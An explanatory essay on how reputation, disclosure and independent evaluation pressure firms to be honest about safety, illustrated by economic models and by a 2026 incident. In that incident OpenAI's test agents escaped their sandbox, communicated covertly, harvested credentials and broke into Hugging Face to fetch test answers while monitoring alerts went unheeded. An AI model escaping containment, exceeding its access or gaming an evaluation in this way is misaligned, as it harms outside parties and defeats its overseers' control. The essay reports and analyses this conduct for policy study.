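# Reputation, disclosure and independent evaluation as sources of regulatory leverage over firms

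## Why outsiders depend on what firms say

Regulatory leverage is the ability of a regulator or the public to change a firm's conduct, either by order or by making some conduct damaging to the firm. It depends on information, because regulators can't punish practices, and customers can't avoid dangers, that they don't know about. But a firm usually holds most of the facts about its products and practices, so everyone else relies largely on what it tells them. This problem exists in many industries, and an incident in July 2026 illustrates it among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

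### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. The public first learned that the company had been attacked from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16. An autonomous AI agent system (software in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps) had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure, harvested credentials and reached some internal datasets. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed the intruder's route from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still did not know which model had powered the attack. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

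The agents were OpenAI's, though OpenAI did not know it at that point either. It described what happened in a technical report of August 26. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went to get them.

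| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the run continue | Nothing |
| July 5–7 | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the package service; they rebuild it, and evaluations resume | Nothing |
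| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and, from July 11, compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| July 16 | No known link to the attack | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack touched OpenAI's data | No change |
| July 19 | An alert points to odd activity in OpenAI's research systems | No change |
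| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies match their evidence | No change |
| July 21 | OpenAI begins a wider review | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |

The table shows two separate problems. The first is that outsiders cannot see inside a firm. Hugging Face was about as well placed as an outsider can be, because it was the victim, had the logs, and had forensic specialists at work. It could describe the attack in detail but could not say whose attack it was.

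The other is that a firm may not know its own state. Suppose a regulator had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its agents had broken into another company. A sincere "not that we know of" would have been badly misleading, and no penalty for lying would have improved it. Pieces of the truth were already in the building, spread across the team that saw the message board in May and the responders of June and July. But OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' communications was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The discovery also owed something to luck. The alert of July 19 came from the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. (Hugging Face might well have got there anyway, since an OpenAI hostname had turned up in its investigation.)

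Once OpenAI did know, its account took weeks to settle. Its July 21 announcement (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the attack partly to a "pre-release model"; a week later it added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies had described materially different routes into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not said what data the agents reached or for how long. The August report reconciled the two routes by explaining that the agents had used exposed user credentials to upload the malicious dataset Hugging Face had described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to strategies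 that nobody had intended. All of this could have happened in good faith, but a reader in late July who relied on OpenAI, the best-informed party, had a partly wrong picture.

### Why safety is hard to judge from outside

Information is asymmetric when one side of a transaction knows more than the other about what is being sold. In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, half are "lemons" worth 4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will pay at most the average, 7,000, so an owner who wants at least 8,000 for a sound car won't sell. A buyer who realizes that only lemons are left will offer 4,000.

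A developer that spends heavily on safety testing is like someone selling a good car to buyers who cannot check its condition. Customers who cannot see the testing have no reason to pay extra for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that in a well-functioning market with perfect information about expected harm, companies should invest the socially optimal amount in safety. It says AI is unlikely to be such a market because consumers cannot directly assess a complex machine-learning model, just as they cannot assess aviation software.

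*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested how people behave in this position by having participants decide how far to rely on AI systems drawn from a pool of varying, hidden quality. Participants adjusted in the right direction over time, but still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Partial disclosure helped markedly by steering people away from the bad systems. Even with full disclosure, participants still delegated less than would have served them.

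Those participants could at least learn as they went, which people often can't do with safety. A buyer can inspect a shirt before paying for it and judge a restaurant after the meal, but a patient who recovers from an operation usually cannot tell whether it was necessary. Economists call something like the operation a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after buying it. Safety tends to be a credence good because it concerns rare events. If a system has a one-in-twenty chance of a serious failure each year, its record will look the same as a safe system's in nineteen years out of twenty.

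*AI Certification* (2021) makes a further distinction that fits the July attack well. Outsiders can detect some hidden qualities, such as a chatbot's tendency to get medical facts wrong, but only as trends over repeated observation. They cannot detect others, which the paper calls "Potemkin attributes", without information from inside the firm. How well a developer seals its test environments is one of these, since nobody could have found that out by using ChatGPT, however long they used it.

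People could instead track failures after release and mark down the firms that have them. *The Role of Cooperation* objects that this leaves the public exposed in the meantime, which matters most where a failure is irreversible or catastrophic. The published record is not a good substitute at present either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects where information is scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely shows the precise conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

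### What firms publish and who checks it

A safety claim is a firm's statement that its product or practice meets some standard of safety, and it must be specific enough to be true or false. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. OpenAI made a safety claim on July 28 when it said that its test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The agents got out by an indirect route, which shows that even a specific claim can establish little about safety.

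A self-report is information that a firm supplies about its own conduct, tests or incidents. Disclosure is the publication of such information, by choice or because the law requires it. A confidential filing to a regulator is therefore a self-report but not a disclosure. Independent evaluation is a check of a firm's claims by a body the firm does not control. Reputational loss is what a firm loses, apart from fines and damages, when customers, investors or staff trust it less.

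Frontier AI developers make most of their safety disclosures in two kinds of document. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold; OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Both are self-reports, and their coverage is limited. A system card accompanies a published model, so readers of system cards would have had no warning of the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which was never going to be published.

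Evaluators can be non-profits, companies or government bodies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how staff from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the July incident over six days on OpenAI's premises. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate OpenAI's findings, but it is a borderline case under the definition of independence because it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers as an expert. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and OpenAI cited the results in its July announcement. Brundage and colleagues want for-profit and non-profit bodies to do much more of this work, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

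### When telling the truth pays

Suppose now that a firm does know the truth, and that the truth is unwelcome. It can report the truth or make a false safety claim. Let G be the gain from the false claim: the sales and investment it keeps, and the months of extra work it avoids. Let p be the chance that someone exposes the claim as false, F the legal penalty if that happens, and R the reputational loss from being caught, over and above what an honest admission would have cost. The false claim brings in G and carries an expected cost of p times the sum of F and R. A firm that cares only about the balance reports the truth when

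p × (F + R) > G

In an invented example, G = 100, F = 1 and R = 500, all in millions of dollars. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the expected cost of lying is 0.1 × 501 = 50.1, which is less than G, so lying is profitable. If the chance is 0.25, the expected cost rises to 125.25 and lying loses money. The break-even point is p = 100/501, or just under one in five.

Customers, investors and employees who care about honesty raise R. Disclosure raises p because it puts specific claims on the record, where journalists, rivals or former employees can check them against other facts. Independent evaluation raises p more directly, since the evaluator may see material that the firm would never publish. Law sets F, and it can also raise p through inspections and compelled documents. It can reduce G as well, by making firms give up profits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident,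 seeking profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Because p multiplies everything else, the effect of strengthening any one pressure depends heavily on a firm's starting position. With the numbers above and p at 0.1, adding 10 million to the fine raises the expected cost of lying by 1 million. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 50.1 million, just enough to change the firm's decision. To achieve that through the fine alone, a legislature would have to raise it from 1 million to about 500 million. If p is zero, neither the fine nor the potential loss of reputation deters the firm, however large they are.

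The condition also helps interpret a firm's good behaviour. By July 20 Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and had an OpenAI hostname in its evidence. Exposure was so likely that a denial would have been unwise for almost any firm. The prompt announcement of July 21 is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a secret known only to its staff. The August report is somewhat better evidence, since it included missed alerts that outsiders would have struggled to find. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, so OpenAI was still under some outside pressure.

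The inequality applies only to a firm that knows the truth, and OpenAI did not know it on July 17. Penalties for false claims may even make ignorance attractive, because a firm that never runs a test cannot knowingly misreport the result. Requiring firms to investigate, or having someone else do it, helps against ignorance.

It also assumes that the firm is a single decision-maker who gives future losses as much weight as present gains. But managers benefit now, through this year's sales or the next funding round, and may have left before the lie is exposed. If a manager counts a loss some years away at half its value, the expected cost of 125.25 in the example falls to about 63, and lying becomes profitable again.

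Some harms are also too large for any penalty to match, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a false claim could lead to damage many times the firm's worth, F and R stop rising long before the damage does, and a later penalty cannot undo irreversible harm. The condition also tests honesty rather than safety, since a firm can truthfully report a dangerous practice and continue it.

People who accept all of this disagree about which kind of pressure on firms to rely on. Some think reputation matters most, because a firm that depends on trust will protect it without being told to. Others think publishing the facts is enough, and expect customers, investors and journalists to act on them. Advocates of independent evaluation answer that published facts are still the firm's own version, so someone the firm does not control has to check them. A fourth view is that all of these pressures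 fail when enough money is at stake, unless the law backs them with duties to report, powers to inspect and penalties large enough to matter.

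## The view that reputation keeps firms honest

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that whoever performs first in a bargain has no assurance that the other side will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain greed. People who rely on reputation answer that customers can punish a cheat by going elsewhere. A trusted firm can sell more and charge more for years, and it stands to lose all of that if customers catch it lying. No regulator has to understand the product, write a rule or win a case for this threat to work. The threat also covers qualities that no contract could specify, such as the taste of a hamburger.

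The hamburger example comes from Klein and Leffler (1981). *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* examines how large the threat has to be to keep firms honest. It assumes that no court or regulator enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about wealth, which makes it harder for reputation to work. It also makes assumptions about buyers that help reputation work. They know which firm made each product, can refuse to deal with that firm, and talk to each other so freely that everyone soon hears about a single act of cheating.

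### Why a trusted firm has to charge more

Even perfect word of mouth is not enough to keep firms honest. If competition has pushed the price of a high-quality product down to what it costs to make, an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. It could make a shoddy version, sell it at the full price until buyers found out, and keep what it saved on production. Every firm would do this, buyers would expect it, and the good version would disappear from the market, as the sound cars do in Akerlof's example.

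Now suppose buyers pay more than the product costs to make. The honest firm collects this premium every year for as long as buyers trust it, while a cheat makes a larger profit but makes it only once. The firm keeps its word as long as the present value of the premium (what the whole future stream is worth to it today) exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. For a premium that stays the same forever, that means

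premium per year ÷ r > gain from cheating

where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down future money.

A firm that cheats also collects the higher price on everything it sells before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler show that honesty is still more profitable once the price is high enough, unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At a real interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to be more than 20 times what the firm would have sold honestly.

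They compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. The premium should attract new firms, which would normally undercut the old ones. But buyers know that a seller earning no premium has no reason to be honest, so they avoid sellers that charge too little. Competitors instead spend the money on things that would be worthless to anyone else: a logo, an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one particular store. This spending uses up the excess profit and also works as collateral, because the firm forfeits it when customers stop trusting the name. On this account, heavy advertising is evidence of quality whatever the advertisements contain, since the firm could not recover the money if it cheated.

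A firm will report an unwelcome truth if p × (F + R) > G. Klein and Leffler set the legal penalty, F, to zero and the chance of exposure, p, to one. Their contribution is to explain the reputational loss, R, as the premium the firm would have gone on earning.

### A firm in a hurry

Suppose a firm's customers pay it $50 million a year more than they would pay a seller they didn't trust. If the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, its reputation is worth $50 million / 0.10 = $500 million. At 25%, it is worth $200 million. A false safety claim that brought in $300 million at once would therefore be a bad deal at the 10% rate and a good one at 25%, even for firms with identical products, customers and scruples. The claim would break even at a discount rate of about 17%.

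A firm may favor short-term profit because it is short of cash, or because its managers will have left before the consequences arrive. A race with rivals can make an otherwise patient firm behave the same way. Suppose the firm discounts at 10% but also sees a 15% chance each year that a rival will overtake it and permanently end its premium. The premium stream is then worth only 170 million, and the lie is profitable. Even a 6% yearly chance would be enough to make it so.

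Racing firms may also believe that the contest will end. Klein and Leffler consider what happens if everyone knows the last period in which a firm will sell. The firm will cheat in that period, since it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for minimum quality. The firm then has no premium to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This requires a date that buyers know in advance; if they know only that the firm will close some day, premiums can still keep it honest. A developer that expected to win outright, and to leave its customers with nowhere else to go, would be in a similar position to a firm in its last period, because its customers could no longer punish it.

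But Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting demand to rise needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because more of its income lies ahead. If the 50 million grows by 10% a year, the firm that discounts at 25% values its reputation at 50/(0.25 − 0.10), or about 333 million, and turns down the 300 million. The leading AI developers expect a great deal of growth. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly 1.4 trillion dollars, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing set out a path to more than 2 trillion. On this view, few firms have ever had so much to lose by damaging their reputations.

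Only part of those sums is at stake, though, because a developer with the most capable model might keep many customers who did not trust it. The effect of a race also depends on a firm's place in it. A leader with years of growth ahead has much more reason to protect its reputation than a developer that will fail unless it catches up by next year. If the model of reputation is right, people should be most suspicious of safety claims from developers that are falling behind.

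### Earning trust in the first place

A new firm has no reputation to lose, so why would anyone believe it? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the premium as a repayment of what the firm spent on becoming trusted. Buyers in his model judge a seller by the quality it sold last time. A newcomer has no last time, so it must start by selling good products at the price of the worst ones. (If it could charge more, swindlers could enter, sell rubbish for one period and leave.)

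To put invented numbers on this, let a good product cost 100 dollars to make and the worst legal one 60, with a discount rate of 10% per period. The newcomer makes the good product, sells it for 60 and loses 40. From then on it can charge 104. The 4-dollar premium is a 10% return on the 40 dollars it invested, and it is also just enough to keep the firm honest. Cheating would bring in 104 − 60 = 44 dollars once. Honesty brings in 4 dollars now and 4 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 4/0.10, also 44. In general,

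price = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of making the promised quality and c(q₀) the cost of the minimum.

The working version of the article, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, looks more closely at what happens when buyers are slow to notice bad quality, as they often are with safety features. If buyers have only a one-in-five chance of noticing each period, the premium has to be five times as large, 20 dollars instead of 4. If buyers don't think good quality is worth that much extra, nobody supplies it. Shapiro (1982), *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found a related problem when sellers fix their quality once and for all. Because reputation rewards them only after a delay, quality settles below the level that fully informed buyers would get.

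This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on reputation for safety, because the premium is highest where buyers are slowest to learn. Shapiro's formula suggests that a legal minimum standard would help. If the standard raises the cost of making the worst permitted product from 60 to 80 dollars, a firm that cheats saves less, and the premium needed to keep firms honest falls from 4 dollars to 2. People who believe that reputation keeps firms honest can therefore consistently support some regulation.

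### Who can punish the firm

Klein and Leffler assume that cheating comes to light. The patient firm in the example would gain 300 million from the false claim and lose 500 million if exposed, so the claim becomes unprofitable only when the firm thinks the chance of exposure is above 60%. A developer might well estimate a lower chance for a claim about something no customer can observe, such as whether its test environments are sealed.

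Buyers must also be able to leave. This is easy for someone with a monthly chatbot subscription and several alternatives. It is much harder for a company that has built its own software around one developer's model, and harder still if rival developers seem no safer.

The people who suffer must also be in a position to punish. In the economic models the person who is cheated and the person who decides whether to buy again are the same, but safety failures often hurt somebody else. Hugging Face suffered in July because of a test that OpenAI was running, and not because of anything it had bought from OpenAI. OpenAI's customers would have had to care about a stranger, or fear that they would be next, before leaving on its account. Some might even prefer a cheaper or more capable product whose dangers fall on other people. (Economists have measured what firms in other industries lose in such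 cases.)

Employees can do some of the punishing instead, since they see more than customers do and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he feared increasingly capable models, according to Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*. His departure prompted public statements from the heads of several rival companies. But someone who leaves because he thinks the whole enterprise is dangerous isn't necessarily accusing his employer of dishonesty, so his resignation is better evidence that employees can hurt a developer than that they keep its claims truthful.

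### When one firm's accident damages all of them

If buyers can't tell producers apart, one firm's bad product costs every firm in the industry future sales, as Klein and Leffler note. Economists call this shared standing a collective reputation. It weakens each firm's incentive to stay honest. Suppose a scandal costs five firms 500 million dollars in lost trust, spread evenly. The culprit bears only 100 million of that, so a gain of 300 million from misconduct would tempt even a patient firm. But the other four lose 400 million, and would be willing to spend a good part of that to prevent the scandal.

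After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, one more serious accident at any operator's plant could have ended the whole American nuclear industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, takes its title from this shared risk and describes how the operators responded. Before the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it presented them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

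The arrangement suits an industry whose main problem is that outsiders can't judge it, because people who run reactors can recognize a badly run one. But the case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that peers can identify problems without being able to get them fixed. INPO criticized the plant for years, but the owner acted only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then pressed the owner's board for a change of management, and the top executives left the following year.

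### Self-policing among AI developers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has made a purely reputational argument about the AI industry. According to Zee News, he told an audience that companies should not release a product unless they are confident it is safe, and that "market forces" make new laws unnecessary. At the same event, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should act responsibly whatever their rivals do, and that the world should trust them to do the right thing because it is right. Altman, by contrast, was asking people to believe in his motives, whereas Klein and Leffler's managers behave well even without a conscience, provided the premium is large enough.

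Both men's companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".) The one-page document bears the signatures of Trump, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

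- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

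The signatories also declared that each company is responsible for developing its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI supplied regulation automatically, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the Accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start", in Basu's account.

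Collective reputation helps explain why competitors would sign such a document together. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, and a public that does not follow the industry closely may well blame all developers for what one of them does. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and an AI counterpart to INPO might begin this way. The resemblance is slight at present, because each company hires its own auditor and nothing in the four layers has signatories inspect one another. Crowell & Moring point out that cooperation also carries a legal risk, since plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

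The obvious objection to a pledge is that it is empty if nobody can enforce it. In an earlier US example, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reported that experts thought the companies' existing practices already reflected the promises, and that no regulator would enforce them.

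Defenders can reply that a company that makes a public pledge can be caught breaking it. A developer that never promised to hire an auditor is only doing less than some people would like. If it did promise, a journalist can report the broken promise without having to prove that the missing audit made anyone less safe. Customers and staff are also likely to resent the missing audit more if the developer had promised one. The pledge therefore raises both the chance of exposure and the reputational loss in the inequality.

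This reply was weak when the Accord had no deadlines, because a company could always claim to be working on it. On December 3 the signatories met administration officials and accepted some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| What the companies said they would do | Date | Could an outsider notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Yes, if each company is expected to name its auditor |
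| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 | Yes, since an announcement is public |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Only if the company reveals whether it met |

The dates make the defenders' reply much stronger, but mainly for the easiest steps. A company can hire a lenient auditor by December 31 and still meet the terms of its promise. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so that part of the pledge may have required little of them. Another reason for caution is that the signers included both Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down, and Huang, who had played down the danger. If careful and careless firms find a promise equally easy to make, customers learn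 little about a firm from its signature.

A developer's conduct after the audit would reveal more, especially if the auditor found something expensive to fix. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's own board. No layer requires the developer to publish them, so customers might never learn of a problem they could punish it for.

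## The view that publishing the facts is enough

A simple way to fix the Accord would be to publish the auditors' findings. Customers, investors and journalists could then react to them, and no official would have to decide what level of safety is enough. Bommasani and colleagues expect more transparency to advance accountability, competition and public trust in AI, although they also want someone to verify what firms publish. Some economists have gone further and argued that a firm will publish the facts even if nobody requires it to, because people would take its silence as a sign that it had something to hide.

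### Why silence can give a firm away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose every firm's product has a safety level somewhere from 0 to 100, and all levels are equally common. Each firm knows its own level and can either prove it to buyers at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If every firm published nothing, buyers would assume that each product was of average quality, 50 out of 100. Every firm above 50 would gain by publishing, so it does. Buyers now know that a silent firm is somewhere between 0 and 50 and assume 25, which gives the firms between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The average among silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

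A firm that scores 30 would prefer that no firm published its score. It publishes only because buyers would otherwise assume its score was even lower. Unlike the firms in Klein and Leffler's model, it has this incentive even if it earns no premium and doesn't care about next year's sales, so the argument applies even to a developer in a hurry.

The ban on lying carries a lot of weight, though. If a firm at 10 could simply announce 90, buyers would ignore all announcements and the unravelling would never start. (When a firm's statements about itself deserve belief is a large question of its own.)

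### When a silent firm may have nothing to tell

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors often don't know whether a silent manager has any information to reveal. The same is true of safety. Suppose the scale still runs from 0 to 100, but half of all firms have never tested their product. An untested firm has no result to publish, and it can't prove that it has none.

Let t be the level that buyers assume when a firm is silent. A firm that has tested will publish any result above t and hide any result below it. The silent firms are therefore a mixture. Half of all firms are silent because they haven't tested, and their average level is 50. A further share, 0.5 × t/100, have tested and are hiding results that average t/2. If buyers are right on average, t must equal the average of the whole mixture:

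t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000, which gives t ≈ 41. A firm with a result of 60 publishes it, while a firm with a result of 35 stays silent and buyers credit it with 41. The unravelling stops there because buyers can't tell firms with bad results from firms that don't know their results. The firms that don't know are undervalued, since their average level is 50 and buyers also credit them with 41.

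How much firms can hide depends on how many of them might plausibly be ignorant:

| Share of firms that have not tested | Tested firms hide results below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Most silent firms in the top row are innocent, but almost none in the bottom row are. An outsider could therefore learn a lot by finding out which firms have run a test, even without seeing any results.

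The right to withhold results gives firms a reason to test. In the top row, an untested firm gets 41. If it tests in private, publishes a good result and withholds a bad one, it can expect about 59. If it had to publish any result, it could expect only 50, the same value buyers would then assume for a firm that hadn't tested. So a law that forces firms to publish every result could lead them to run fewer tests, unless it also forces them to test.

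Publishing may also harm a firm. Suppose that, in the earlier case where every firm has tested, publishing does as much damage as losing 10 points of safety. A firm at 18 would end up with 8 if it published. If all firms below 20 stay silent, buyers assume each scores 10, so the firm at 18 does better by staying silent. In general, firms hide any score below twice the damage from publishing.

### A developer that says nothing about a risk

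Both problems affect AI developers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly grading of developers, complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. The assessment included no data on how well the company's models can do AI research, an ability that could speed up the creation of more dangerous models. xAI may never have run the tests, or it may have run them and disliked the results. A reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom would assume the worst, while one who followed Dye would lower their opinion of xAI without assuming the worst.

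The more likely a developer is to have run a test, the more its silence about the result should count against it. If most of its rivals measure a danger and the test is cheap, a large developer that doesn't mention the danger has probably either seen a bad result or chosen not to look, and neither is reassuring. Silence about a danger nobody has thought of means very little. Before July 2026, OpenAI's leaders could honestly have omitted the leaks in their test environment from a system card, because they didn't know how serious the leaks were.

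Developers publish tests of their models' capabilities more readily than tests of their risks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 13 companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Twelve had published tests of what their flagship model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could bring lawsuits. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for not answering 27 of the Index's 100 questions.

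The other nine companies would have a strong reason to publish if customers assumed the worst about them, but customers may not be that suspicious. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Guessers did better when they got prompt feedback after each round, but people who use AI seldom get such feedback about rare dangers.

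### Restaurants that had to show their grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Restaurants received an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for a score in the 80s and a C for a score in the 70s. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post their grades, while others let the owners decide.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant takings and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose, and diners began to respond to hygiene. Takings went up by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

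Scores rose even in cities that left posting to the owner, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. The county inspected every restaurant, so diners knew that an owner who didn't post a grade had one and had chosen not to show it. Inspectors assigned the grades, so an owner could hide a C but couldn't change it to an A. AI developers are rarely subject to either universal inspection or grading by outsiders.

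The study became a standard example of how publication can protect people, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) disputed its most important result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They collected more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

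Their reanalysis does not overturn the other results, so diners may still have rewarded clean restaurants and owners may still have cleaned their kitchens. But scores improved without a clear fall in illness, so owners may have learned to do well in inspections, or inspectors may have become reluctant to mark a restaurant just below a grade boundary. Finding out whether publication makes people safer requires measuring the harm as well as the grade.

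### Surgeons who could choose their patients

A grade can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The idea was that patients would choose the better surgeons and the others would try to improve.

A surgeon can also lower the death rate by avoiding patients who are likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 very sick ones with a 12% risk. The expected death rate is 4%. If the surgeon turns the 20 away, it falls to 2% without any improvement in skill. The states adjusted their figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that no statistical adjustment includes.

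David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*. They used 1987 to 1994 records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance program, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured illness by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before treatment. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4 to 5% healthier by this measure, relative to patients elsewhere. Surgeons there performed more operations, but the additional operations went to healthier patients.

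Hospitals and patients became better matched, but on balance costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. The study concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

AI developers choose which risks to test and how. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized developers for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and for not discussing how they choose risks. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the questions used to test it. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. If customers began to choose developers by published safety results, developers would have more reason to pick easy tests.

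### Scoring what developers publish

Several groups now try to do for AI developers what the hygiene cards did for restaurants. A customer is unlikely to read a dozen system cards, but might glance at a league table. The most systematic effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

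- 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost;
- 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its risks;
- 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

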